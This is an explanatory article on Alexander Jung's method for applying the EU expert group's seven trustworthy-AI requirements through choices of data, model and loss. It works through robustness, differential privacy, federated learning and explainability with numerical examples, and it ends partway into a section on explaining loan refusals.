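# Alexander Jung on trustworthy AI and the EU High-Level Expert Group requirements

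## The seven EU requirements and Jung's three design choices

In European Union policy, trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust. The definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), a panel that the European Commission appointed to advise it on AI strategy. On 8 April 2019 the HLEG presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set out seven key requirements for the people who build and run AI systems. Alexander Jung, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland, argues that an engineer can act on these requirements through three ordinary decisions: which data to train on, which prediction rules to allow, and how to score a wrong prediction. This approach gives nearly step-by-step instructions for some requirements but leaves most of the work undone for others.

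### What the expert group asked for

The HLEG published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final list below follows the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Jung numbers the items KR1 to KR7.

1. Human agency and oversight (KR1): people should be able to make informed decisions about and with an AI system, and a human being must be in a position to oversee it.
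2. Technical robustness and safety (KR2): developers should make systems accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance (KR3): whoever runs a system should protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of the data, and control access to it.
4. Transparency (KR4): developers should keep data and systems traceable, explain decisions in a way that suits the listener, and let people know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
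5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (KR5): developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve the people whom a system affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being (KR6): AI should benefit everyone, future generations included, and developers should consider its effects on society and the environment.
7. Accountability (KR7): someone must answer for a system and its results, auditors must be able to examine it, and people must have an accessible way to obtain redress.

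The guidelines are not legally binding; binding rules came later, with the AI Act. But Jung and Diana Pfau, his colleague in Aalto's computer science department, point out in *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2025) that the guidelines' ultimate legal basis is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the preprint, Pfau and Jung (2024) match requirements to particular Charter articles. They trace human agency to the rights to dignity and liberty (Articles 1 and 6), technical robustness to the rights to life and to the integrity of the person (Articles 2 and 3), and fairness to the ban on discrimination (Article 21).

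The HLEG knew that such a list is hard to apply. It let organisations try out an assessment list from June to December 2019 and presented the final version, a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, in July 2020, the month its mandate ended. A team can use the checklist to review its system requirement by requirement, but it still has to decide which model to train and on which data. Jung's work starts with these decisions.

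### From a textbook to a table

The scheme came out of Jung's teaching and predates his writing on the guidelines. The tutorial *Machine Learning* (2018) grew from lecture notes for courses he had co-taught at Aalto University since 2015, and Springer published the resulting textbook, *Machine Learning: The Basics*, in 2022. The tutorial's abstract describes machine learning methods as combinations of a model, a loss and an optimisation procedure. Jung's group at Aalto describes the textbook's three components as data, model and loss function.

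In October 2024 Pfau and Jung posted the preprint in which they ask what each of the seven requirements means for data, model and loss. *Design Criteria for Trustworthy AI*, an undated bachelor's thesis from Aalto, has the same plan. It reviews the literature and fills in a matrix of the seven requirements against the same three components. Lauri Savioja supervised the thesis and Jung was its advisor. The abstract mentions the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, so the thesis is no older than that, but it may have come before or after the preprint.

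In spring 2025, Jung covered the requirements in a lecture for the Aalto course CS-E4740. Jung (2025), *Trustworthy FL*, lists all seven and then works out the mathematics of robustness, privacy and explainability. The journal version of the article with Pfau appeared the same year in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*. It added a table that pairs every requirement with every design choice, and each cell refers to the part of the article that discusses the pair. For the first five requirements, each cell has its own subsection. The three cells for societal and environmental well-being all refer to one undivided section, and the three for accountability refer to another, which suggests that splitting the problem into data, model and loss helped less with these two requirements.

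The latest text is a second textbook, *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026). Its eighth chapter, "Trustworthy FL", has sections on the first six requirements but none on accountability.

### Data, model and loss

The second textbook repeatedly uses weather prediction as an example. A data point is the weather on one day at one station of the Finnish Meteorological Institute. Its features, which the engineer wants to use for the prediction, are the station's name, its latitude and longitude, and the time of the measurement. Its label, the quantity to predict, is the highest daytime temperature in degrees Celsius, for instance −20. The same day has many other properties that are used as neither features nor labels. Deciding what to treat as a data point, a feature or a label is thus a design choice, and Jung considers defining data points one of the most crucial steps in applying machine learning.

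A prediction rule h, which Jung calls a hypothesis, turns the features x into a guess h(x) for the label y. The model H is the set of rules a learning method can choose from. A linear model, for example, contains every rule of the form h(x) = wᵀx, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights w are the parameters of the rule. The loss function L((x, y), h) measures how bad the guess is for a given data point. A common choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))².

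Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the three together. Given m data points for training, it means finding the rule in the model with the smallest average loss:

ĥ = the h in H that minimises (1/m) · Σᵣ L((xᵣ, yᵣ), h), with r = 1, …, m

Suppose the training data are three winter days with highs of −20, −18 and −16, and the model contains only rules that ignore the features and predict the same number every day. With the squared error, a constant guess of −17 has an average loss of (9 + 1 + 1)/3, about 3.67. A guess of −18 has an average loss of (4 + 0 + 4)/3, about 2.67. No other constant does better, because the average squared error is always lowest at the mean of the labels.

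The engineer wants a small loss on future days, and the average loss on past days is only a proxy for it. Nobody knows the probability distribution of future days, so engineers estimate the loss on a validation set, which consists of data points they keep out of training. A rule overfits if its training error is small and its validation error is much larger. The risk of overfitting grows with the size of the model relative to the number of data points.

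Engineers have mostly judged their choices of data, model and loss by how much computation the training takes and how well the learned rule predicts. (For linear regression, one step of the usual iterative training method takes around m × d arithmetic operations, where d is the number of features.) Pfau and Jung hold that ERM design has so far put accuracy ahead of trustworthiness, and that the EU requirements add criteria for judging the same choices. A method should be accurate and need little computation, but it should also be sufficiently robust, privacy-friendly, fair and explainable. On this view, a meteorologist who has to check forecasts by hand might rightly prefer a linear model with two features to a deep neural network with a slightly smaller validation error.

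Robustness is not quite a new criterion, since Pfau and Jung list robustness against outliers among the statistical concerns that already guide ERM. The four added properties also do not cover all seven requirements, because none is dedicated to oversight, social effects or accountability. Pfau and Jung do grant that technical design is only one pillar of trustworthy AI.

### One aim, three ways to reach it

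Why work with three components, when a single well-chosen loss function might do? The answer is that an engineer can often reach an aim through whichever component is easiest to change. The standard case is regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting. It takes three forms:

- adding data, for instance altered copies of the data points already in the training set;
- adding a penalty αR(h) to the average loss, where the number α sets its strength;
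- restricting the model, for instance to weight vectors of length 10 or less.

Pfau and Jung call the three approaches "essentially equivalent". For a linear model with squared error, a short calculation shows how altered data turn into a penalty. Replace the features x of a data point by x + n, where n is random noise with mean zero and variance a in every feature, uncorrelated between features. Leave the label y as it is. The prediction error is now

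y − wᵀ(x + n) = (y − wᵀx) − wᵀn

and its square has three parts: (y − wᵀx)², then −2(y − wᵀx)wᵀn, and finally (wᵀn)². Take the average over the noise. The first part contains no noise and stays the same. The second vanishes, because n has mean zero. The third becomes a‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, because each feature's noise contributes its variance a times the square of its weight. Hence

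E[(y − wᵀ(x + n))²] = (y − wᵀx)² + a‖w‖²

Training on a very large number of noisy copies therefore amounts to training on the original data with the penalty a‖w‖², a method called ridge regression. Jung states the result for Gaussian noise, but the calculation uses only the noise's mean and variances.

For a single data point with x = 1, y = 2 and weight w = 3, the prediction is 3 and the loss is 1. Suppose two copies replace the point, one with x shifted up by 0.5 and one with x shifted down by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. The predictions are then 4.5 and 1.5, the losses are 6.25 and 0.25, and the average loss is 3.25. The formula also gives 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25.

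The shifts also change the best weight. On the original data point, w = 2 predicts perfectly. On the two shifted copies, the average loss is smallest at w = 1.6. Adding the penalty 0.25w² to the loss on the original point also gives w = 1.6. The third route keeps the original data and loss but allows only weights between −1.6 and 1.6, and ERM again gives w = 1.6, the upper limit.

This equivalence depends on the data and the loss. If the label is 4 instead of 2, the same penalty corresponds to a limit of 3.2 instead of 1.6, so an engineer cannot convert a penalty into a restriction on the model before seeing the training set. Under the absolute error |y − h(x)|, the two shifted copies raise the loss of the rule w = 3 from 1 to 1.5 when the label is 2, but from 0 to 1.5 when the label is 3. No penalty that depends on w alone can reproduce both increases.

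The algebra is still useful in practice. A hospital that is not allowed to alter its patient records can add a penalty instead, and a team whose training software has a fixed loss function can alter the data. But the algebra starts from a penalty that somebody has already written down, such as a‖w‖², and does not show whether a requirement such as human oversight corresponds to any such term.

### Many devices: federated learning

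In his lecture and second textbook, Jung extends the scheme to federated learning (FL), in which many devices, such as phones, hospital computers or weather stations, train models together and exchange model parameters instead of raw data. In FL, the predictions that users of an AI service receive come from the model on their own device, so Jung concludes that regulations for AI also apply to FL.

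Each device i has its own parameters wᵢ and its own local loss Lᵢ(wᵢ), typically the average loss on the data that it has collected. One weather station may have too few days on record to train a good model alone. Jung therefore links devices with similar data and gives each link a weight Aᵢⱼ, which is larger the more similar devices i and j are. For weather stations, geographical distance is a reasonable first guess at similarity. All devices then train together by solving one problem, generalised total variation minimisation (GTVMin):

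minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(wᵢ) + α · Σ Aᵢⱼ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over w₁, …, wₙ

The first sum runs over the n devices. The second runs over all linked pairs and penalises differences between neighbours, and α sets the weight of this penalty. When α = 0, every device trains a separate model by plain ERM. As α grows, the models become nearly equal within larger and larger groups of devices. Beyond a certain value of α, they are nearly equal everywhere, provided that links connect the whole network. If the network has two parts with no link between them, each part ends up with its own model.

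Two devices with one parameter each illustrate this. Suppose their local losses are w₁² and (w₂ − 4)², and the link between them has weight 1. Trained separately, the devices would have parameters 0 and 4. With the link included, the gap between the parameters at the solution is 4/(1 + 2α). The gap is 4 for α = 0 and about 1.33 for α = 1, where the parameters are about 1.33 and 2.67. For α = 10, it is about 0.19, and both parameters are close to 2.

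For a single device, GTVMin is again ERM with a penalty, which here contains the neighbours' parameters. The engineer still chooses the data, model and loss, now for every device, and also chooses the links between devices and α. A large α suits devices that face the same prediction task, since each benefits from the others' data without receiving any of it. Forcing one model on all devices does harm when they collect very different kinds of data. Jung advises engineers to set α for accuracy, using validation or a probabilistic analysis of the solutions.

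## Robustness and privacy as properties of the training method

Jung's case is strongest for technical robustness and privacy, because statisticians and computer scientists could measure both long before 2019. To measure either one, an engineer compares two runs of the same training method on slightly different inputs. If the learned rule hardly changes, a faulty sensor or an attacker can do little damage, and an outsider who sees the rule can infer little about any one data point.

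### Training on damaged data

Pfau and Jung define robustness through a second, perturbed run of ERM. The first run uses the data D, model H and loss L that the engineer intended. The second uses D̃, H̃ and L̃, for instance because a sensor failed, a software update changed the model or someone tampered with the loss function:

h̃ = the h in H̃ that minimises the average of L̃((x, y), h) over the data points in D̃

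The engineer first has to specify an uncertainty set of all disturbances that the system should withstand. The method is robust if h̃ stays close to the undisturbed rule ĥ for every disturbance in this set. Most results that Pfau and Jung collect concern disturbed data.

A standard measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted data that a method tolerates before its result can become arbitrarily wrong. If the labels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model contains only constant predictions, minimizing the squared error gives the mean and minimizing the absolute error gives the median, both of which are 3. If a fault turns the 5 into 100, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3. If the fault turns it into a million, the mean rises to 200,002 and the median is still 3. A single corrupted label can therefore make the mean arbitrarily wrong, so its breakdown point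 is zero. The median has a breakdown point of 50%.

The Huber loss is a compromise between squared error and absolute error. For an error e, it equals e²/2 when |e| is at most a threshold T, and T|e| − T²/2 when |e| is larger. Beyond the threshold the loss grows linearly, so a distant data point influences the prediction no more than one at distance T. With T = 10, the constant prediction with the lowest total loss for the data points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 5, and it stays at 5 if the 100 becomes a million. With T = 2, the best constant prediction is 3.

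These losses protect against wrong labels, but much less against wrong features. For example, a training set might have four data points with x = 1 and y = 1, and a fifth with y = 0 and a corrupted feature x = 1000. For a rule that predicts wx, the total absolute error is 4|1 − w| + 1000|w|. Because of the corrupted feature, this error is smallest at w = 0, even though w = 1 fits the other four points perfectly.

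### Preparing for the worst features

An engineer can instead assume that an adversary will change the features and choose the rule with the smallest loss in the worst case. For a linear model with absolute error, this worst case has a simple formula. Let the adversary change feature j of data point r by uᵣⱼ, with a budget η for each feature column: the absolute changes to feature j, added up over all data points, may not exceed η. The labels stay as they are. If eᵣ = yᵣ − wᵀxᵣ is the original error on data point r, the new error is eᵣ − Σⱼ wⱼuᵣⱼ, and the triangle inequality gives

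Σᵣ |eᵣ − Σⱼ wⱼuᵣⱼ| ≤ Σᵣ |eᵣ| + Σⱼ |wⱼ| Σᵣ |uᵣⱼ| ≤ Σᵣ |eᵣ| + η Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The adversary can reach this upper limit by using the whole budget on one data point and shifting each of its features by η in the direction that increases the error. The worst-case total error is therefore exactly the original total plus η times the sum of the absolute weights, so here, too, changing the data amounts to adding a penalty to the loss.

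For w = (3, −1), the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is 4. With η = 0.5, the adversary can therefore add 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the total error, regardless of the number of data points, m. Pfau and Jung write the result as a loss per data point, |y − h(x)| + η‖w‖₁, which omits a factor of 1/m from the penalty η‖w‖₁. Adding up their formula over 1,000 data points would count the penalty 1,000 times.

The derivation leaves η to the engineer. A sensor's data sheet may state its tolerance, but for a deliberate attacker η is a guess.

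### How much corruption any method can survive

Engineers can also work on the data, by adding adversarially altered points to the training set or by removing outliers. Pfau and Jung cite a limit on how much corruption such techniques can withstand in two-class classification, where an attacker may replace a share of the training data with anything. A method can guarantee an error rate below e only if this share is at most e/(1 + e), which is about 9% for e = 0.1.

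To see where the limit comes from, suppose two candidate rules agree on 90% of all cases and give opposite answers on the other 10%. Among 1,000 correctly labeled data points, about 100 come from that 10%. Suppose an attacker adds 100 points from the same group with the opposite label, which make up 9.1% of the new total of 1,100. The data now support both rules equally, so no method can tell which is right, and choosing the wrong one misclassifies 10% of all cases.

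This is consistent with the median's breakdown point of 50%, which is the share of corrupted data at which the result can become arbitrarily bad. Accuracy can suffer well below that share.

Robustness alone does not make a system useful. Jung notes that a system that always returns the parameters w = 0, whatever the training data, is perfectly robust. Similarly, a classifier that must give the same answer for any two inputs within some fixed distance of each other must give the same answer everywhere, because one can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than that distance.

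### Corrupted devices in a network

In federated learning, an attacker may control whole devices and send false parameters to their neighbours. GTVMin penalises the squared difference between neighbours' parameters, so a device that relies only on its neighbours ends up at the mean of their parameters. If three neighbours send 2.0, 2.2 and a false 500, the mean is about 168.

Jung recommends penalising the plain distance ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ instead of its square. The device at the centre then computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all received parameter vectors, which is 2.2 in the example. With squared distances, a neighbour pulls the solution harder the further away it is, whereas with plain distances every neighbour pulls with strength 1. If the solution lay far from the honest devices, they would all pull it in nearly the same direction, with a combined strength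 close to their number, and a corrupted minority would be too small to keep it there.

The argument holds only if honest devices resemble one another. A hospital with unusual patients may send unusual parameters in good faith. In *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2025), a survey organised by the seven EU requirements, Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues warn that robust ways of combining parameters can discard useful information along with the outliers.

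### A tension inside GTVMin

The textbook chapter contains two further robustness results for GTVMin with the squared penalty, and they pull α in opposite directions. The first concerns errors in the labels. Jung assumes that all n devices share the same true parameters and bounds how far the average of the learned parameters can be from the truth:

squared error ≤ 2(λ + λ²/(λ₂α)) · E/(nμ²)

E measures the total size of the label errors, λ and μ depend only on the features, and λ₂ is larger when the links connect the network better. The bound is smaller when α is large and the network is well connected, because devices can then average out one another's errors. With λ = λ₂ = 1, the term in brackets falls from 11 at α = 0.1 to 2 at α = 1.

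The second result concerns false messages. Let v be the weighted average of the parameters that a device receives, d the total weight of its links, and (σ/2)(w − a)² its local loss, so that a is the parameter it would choose alone. Its next parameter is

w = (σa + 2αd·v)/(σ + 2αd)

A share 1/(1 + σ/(2αd)) of any change in v thus passes into the device's own model. Jung shows that this share is an upper limit for other losses with curvature of at least σ. A smaller share is better, so Jung recommends a small α and few neighbours. With σ = α = 1, the share is 0.80 for d = 2 and 0.95 for d = 10. Reducing α to 0.1 at d = 2 lowers the share to 0.29, but the same change raised the bracket in the error bound from 2 to 11.

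How many neighbours a device should have depends on the threat. The share of 0.95 applies when the whole average v moves. If only one of ten equally weighted neighbours is corrupted, v moves by a tenth of that neighbour's change, and just under 0.10 of the change gets through. If one of two neighbours is corrupted, 0.40 gets through. Few links are therefore better against an attacker who controls a fixed proportion of the devices, but many links are better when a single device is faulty. Many links also help the network stay well connected when some connections fail.

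The conflict over α remains in both cases. Jung usually sets α by validation, but this will not resolve the conflict unless the engineer also tests with corrupted messages.

### Privacy leakage and differential privacy

Federated learning keeps raw data on the device, but the shared parameters still depend on those data. Jung gives the example of people with heart-rate sensors who may not want an employer to see their readings. Suppose a device shares only a user's mean heart rate over all runs, which is 140 after ten runs and 142 after eleven. The heart rate in the eleventh run must have been 11 × 142 − 10 × 140 = 162.

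Jung describes such leakage as a question of invertibility. Training maps a dataset to parameters, and an outsider tries to recover the data from those parameters. Data can leak even if this map has no exact inverse. For example, many different sets of eleven heart rates have a mean of 142, but someone who knows the mean and ten of the rates can calculate the eleventh.

Differential privacy makes this inference unreliable by adding randomness. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one data point. A method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

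Prob{A(D) ∈ S} ≤ exp(ε) · Prob{A(D′) ∈ S} + δ

With ε = δ = 0, the output has the same distribution for both datasets and reveals nothing about the data point. Larger values allow more leakage. Jung also expresses the guarantee as a limit on any test for telling D from D′: exp(ε) times the false-alarm rate, plus the miss rate, is at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test with 5% false alarms must miss at least 86% of the real cases. For ε = 8, the guarantee would permit a test with 5% false alarms and almost no misses, though actual attacks may be much less accurate.

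The differential privacy guarantee still holds after any later processing of the output that does not use the original data again. How much it protects a person depends on what counts as one data point. If each run is one data point, a person with 500 runs has much weaker protection than a person with one. Jung calls the definition of neighbouring datasets a design choice, and the EU requirement does not set a value for ε.

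The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise to the output. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the output that replacing one data point can cause. In the 2025 lecture, Jung states that the noise strength is "chosen inversely to sensitivity", which is the wrong way round. A method that reacts strongly to single data points needs more noise to hide them. Section 9.2 of the 2026 textbook has the correct rule. There Jung gives the standard deviation of Gaussian noise as at least

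σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε

which is proportional to the sensitivity. (The theorem behind this formula covers values of ε below 1.) Suppose a device limits all heart rates to between 40 and 200 before averaging. Replacing one run then changes the mean of 1,000 runs by at most 0.16, and for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 beats per minute. For eleven runs, Δ is 14.5 and the standard deviation is 141, which makes the published mean useless. In federated learning, devices share parameters over many rounds, and the noise needed for a given total guarantee grows with the number of rounds.

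### Privacy through data, model and loss

Noise on the output is only one option, and Pfau and Jung describe at least one measure for each of the three design choices. For the data, they propose replacing the features x with new features z = Fx that carry no linear trace of a sensitive attribute s. Let c be the vector of covariances between the features and s. The map is

F = I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²

where I is the identity matrix. For c = (3, 4), ‖c‖² = 25 and F has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying F by c gives (0, 0), so the new features are uncorrelated with s. A customer with x = (2, 1) becomes z = (0.8, −0.6). The two new features are always multiples of the single number 4x₁ − 3x₂, so everything that the original features contained in the direction of c is lost, including whatever was useful for predicting the label.

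If the features and the attribute jointly follow a normal distribution, uncorrelated features reveal nothing about the attribute. Otherwise, they can still reveal it completely. For example, let x be a single feature with a standard normal distribution and let the attribute be s = x² − 1. The covariance is E[x³] − E[x] = 0, so x meets the criterion without being changed, but anyone who sees x can calculate s exactly.

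Pfau and Jung also describe a stricter criterion, the privacy funnel, which minimises the mutual information between z and s while keeping a required amount of information about the label. Mutual information captures nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. Computing it exactly requires the true probability distribution, so in practice engineers have to estimate it.

Pfau and Jung suggest shallower decision trees for the model. A tree divides the feature space into regions and makes one prediction in each. If a region contains a single training point, the prediction there reveals that point's label. A shallower tree can ensure a minimum number of points per region, though this helps little if they all have the same label.

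An engineer can add noise to the loss through a random linear term bᵀw in the training objective. If the model predicts a constant w and the loss is the squared error, this term moves the solution from the mean of the labels to the mean minus b/2, so the output is again noisy. This method can provide differential privacy if b has a suitable distribution and the slope and curvature of the loss are limited.

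The feature map and the shallow tree come with no such guarantee, but a feature map might hide information that differential privacy does not. Differential privacy protects the people in the training set from the consequences of being in it, but a differentially private model may still predict a stranger's diagnosis from shopping habits.

None of these measures controls who can open the raw records or ensures that they are accurate. The requirement covers both under data governance. On data governance, Pfau and Jung refer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including its impact assessments and data protection officers.

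### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call the loss of performance under differential privacy the most critical open challenge in defending federated learning against attacks that infer private data. The size of this loss varies widely. On MNIST, an easily classified set of handwritten digits, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a method whose accuracy at ε = 0.5 closely matches that of the same model without differential privacy.

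Privacy is harder to combine with accuracy on medical data. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), a model trained on genomic data reached about 93% accuracy without differential privacy and became nearly useless at ε = 10. At ε = 200 it still worked, but it leaked who was in the training set. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more gradual decline. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.84 to 0.78 at ε ≈ 13.4 and to 0.65 at ε ≈ 6.6. The score also depended on how the devices' updates were combined, and a standard method reached only 0.72 at ε ≈ 13.4.

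The largest of these experiments suggests that the performance lost to privacy protection depends on how much a model still has to learn from the protected data. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They measured how reliably a model ranks images with a finding above images without it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. At ε ≤ 1, models first trained on other chest X-rays lost 5.1 points on average, scoring 82.1. Models first trained on labelled everyday photographs lost 17.8 points, scoring 66.8. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the photograph-based model dropped from 88.5 to 59.4.

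But the chest X-rays used for pretraining are also patient data, and the first group of models was trained without protecting them. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied differential privacy to pretraining too, the average score at ε ≤ 1 was 77.2. If a hospital reports only the ε of its final training step, that figure may not cover the privacy risk to patients whose images were used in pretraining.

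Language models show a similar spread. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79.5% to 48.3% at ε = 8. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) covers a later training stage, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Private training kept 85% to 90% of the improvement on two sets of mathematics problems, where there was little to gain, and 45% on common-sense questions.

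Google trained a language model with one billion parameters under differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, found it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It answered 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, against 40% for a comparable Google model trained without differential privacy. But they could not detect any memorised training text, whereas all the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorised some. The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a fact that appears in many documents has less protection than the small ε suggests.

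## Transparency and fairness: whether the measures capture the requirement

Transparency and fairness are harder to measure than robustness and privacy, because explainability has no agreed measure and fairness has several competing ones. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* and concluded that requirements such as robustness can rely on established metrics, while human-centred ones often call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Jung nevertheless proposes a numerical measure of explainability, and he and Pfau collect several formulas for fairness. An engineer can train a model on any of these measures, but a good score does not always mean that the system meets the requirement.

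### Records and notices

Part of the transparency requirement has little to do with training. For traceability, Pfau and Jung ask developers to document the source of the training data, the model, the loss function and the optimisation method, and suggest logging the model's parameters with time stamps. In the preprint, they also recommend datasheets, which record how a dataset was created and what it is for, and model cards, which list a model's performance for different demographic groups.

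For communication, an app can tell users how uncertain its predictions are, as well as that they are dealing with an AI. It could report the validation error, but that is a single figure for all cases. An estimate of how much the label varies among data points with the same features can show users that today's forecast is less certain than yesterday's.

### A model that matches the user's guesses

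Explaining individual predictions is harder, and here Jung has a proposal of his own. He and Pfau call a trained model explainable to a user if its predictions match the user's own. To measure this, the user guesses the label of every data point in a test set. If u(x) is the guess for a data point with features x, and the test set has m′ points, the measure is

E(h) = (1/m′) · Σ L′((x, u(x)), h(x))

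where L′ is a loss function, for instance the squared difference between guess and prediction. For guesses of 10, 12 and 15 and predictions of 11, 12 and 13, E is (1 + 0 + 4)/3, about 1.67. A small E means high explainability. The test points can lie close to one particular case or cover the whole range of cases, depending on what the user wants to understand.

An engineer can add αE to the average loss as a penalty. Suppose that for one data point the true label is 10, the user guesses 14, and the model can choose any prediction p. Training then minimises (p − 10)² + α(p − 14)², which gives p = (10 + 14α)/(1 + α). The prediction is 12 for α = 1, halfway between the true label and the guess, and 10.8 for α = 0.25.

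The engineer can get the same effect by adding the user's guesses to the training set as if they were true labels. If L and L′ are the same function, adding m′ guesses to m ordinary data points is equivalent to a penalty with α = m′/m. For example, one true label of 10 and one guess of 14 average 12, while four true labels of 10 and one guess of 14 average 10.8. The third method is to allow only rules with a small E, such as linear models with few features for a user who understands linear functions.

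In federated learning, Jung adds the penalty to each device's training problem so that each device can adapt to its owner. Because devices share their parameters, an owner's mistakes also pull the neighbours' models in the wrong direction.

### One degree up, one degree up

Jung's lecture example uses a polynomial to predict a day's maximum temperature from its minimum. A high-degree polynomial can swing up and down between the training days, but the user in the example expects the maximum to rise or fall by one degree when the minimum does. For every training day with minimum x and maximum y, Jung therefore creates two user-labelled points, (x + 1, y + 1) and (x − 1, y − 1). A day with a minimum of −5 and a maximum of 1 yields the points (−4, 2) and (−6, 0).

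If a straight line with slope w has an error of r on a training day, its errors on the two new points are r + (w − 1) and r − (w − 1). The average of their squares is r² + (w − 1)², so the penalty is the ordinary training error plus (w − 1)², which pulls the slope towards 1.

This is a reasonable guard against overfitting when there are few training days. But if the true slope is 0.6, the user's intuition is wrong and the penalty pulls the line away from the truth. The "user" is also a formula that Jung applies to the true labels, so the example does not test whether a real person understands the model better.

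### Where the measure comes from

Jung's earliest version of the idea gave the user additional information without changing the model. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) treat an explanation as a way to reduce a user's surprise at a prediction. They measure this reduction by conditional mutual information, which is how much the explanation reduces uncertainty about the prediction for someone who already knows u, a summary of the case.

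Suppose a prediction is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where the three features are independent and each has variance 1. For a user who already knows x₁, the remaining variance is 4 + 1 = 5. Showing this user x₁ leaves it at 5, showing x₃ reduces it to 4, and showing x₂ reduces it to 1. The best one-feature explanation for this user is therefore x₂, even though x₁ has the largest weight. For a user who knows none of the features, it is x₁. Jung and Nardelli tried their method on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, predicting a pixel's brightness from nearby pixels for a user who knew the average brightness of those pixels. They reported the results in an accompanying notebook rather than in the paper.

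In *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, including Jung, change the model instead. They attach a user signal u, such as a survey answer, a keyword or a brain measurement, to every data point and penalise the conditional entropy of the predictions given u. This entropy is low if someone who knows the signal can work out the prediction.

A user can work out a prediction without agreeing with it. If a user's guesses are always exactly four degrees above the predictions, the guesses determine the predictions completely, so the entropy is as low as it can be, but under the later measure E is 16.

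The entropy measure has its own weakness, because limiting entropy can make a model less accurate. In linear regression with one feature, the limit restricts the size of the weight w. Suppose the feature still has a standard deviation of 2 for someone who knows u, and the most accurate weight is 0.9. The prediction then has a standard deviation of 1.8. If the engineer allows at most 1, the weight falls to 0.5. Stricter limits push it towards zero, where the model is perfectly predictable but useless because it predicts the same value for everyone.

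The journal version, *Explainable empirical risk minimization* (2024), includes an experiment with weather data from Nuuksio in Finland for 2020 and 2021. The model predicted each day's maximum temperature from its minimum. The team simulated signals from users with different amounts of knowledge by adding noise with standard deviations of 0, 5, 7.5 and 10 to the true maximum. Stricter limits on entropy raised the prediction error, and reaching the same level of explainability reduced accuracy more when the user signals were noisier.

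In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained decision trees to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The user signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five words most frequent in inappropriate tweets. After checking this signal, the tree could apply at most two further yes-or-no tests. It classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe the depth limit as a limit of two bits on the entropy, but a yes-or-no prediction never has more than one bit of entropy, so every such classifier meets this limit. The result shows that a small tree can do this task well, but it does not test the entropy measure. No human user took part in either experiment.

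### Agreement and explanation

Jung's measure has practical advantages. It is a number that an engineer can train a model to minimise, and it can vary between users, since a doctor and a patient find different models understandable. Many other explanation methods give a person something to look at but do not produce a number to minimise.

The objection is that a model's predictions can match a user's without the user knowing the reasons for them. A lender might have two models that refuse the same applicants, one because of their income and the other because of their postcode. Both have the same E for every user, yet an applicant would have much better grounds for contesting the second. The penalty also pushes a model's predictions towards the user's when the user is wrong, which is when the user could learn most from a different prediction.

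The measure also doesn't fully match the idea behind it. In the preprint, Pfau and Jung start from simulatability, a user's ability to anticipate what the model will predict, but u(x) is the user's own guess at the label. A forecaster who knows that an app always runs two degrees high might expect 10 degrees tomorrow and correctly anticipate that the app will show 12. E is then 4, even though she can simulate the app perfectly.

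Pfau and Jung's texts contain a partial reply. They recommend the measure especially for fields such as healthcare, where expert users can compare their own predictions with the model's. They also allow for panels of experts, whose average guess the model has to match. This reduces the influence of one mistaken expert, but averages can mislead. If one doctor puts a patient's risk at 0% and another at 100%, a prediction of 50% gets a perfect score although neither doctor would have expected it. In the preprint, they treat benchmark datasets labelled by many experts as a special case of a large panel. If those labels also serve as the truth, E is the test error, so explainability no longer differs from accuracy.

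### Reasons for a refusal

Someone contesting a decision needs reasons for it, and Pfau and Jung discuss three established ways to provide them. An example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank calculates a score by subtracting an applicant's debts from half their income, both in thousands of euros, and approves loans for scores of 10 or higher. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 8 scores 7, so the bank refuses the loan.

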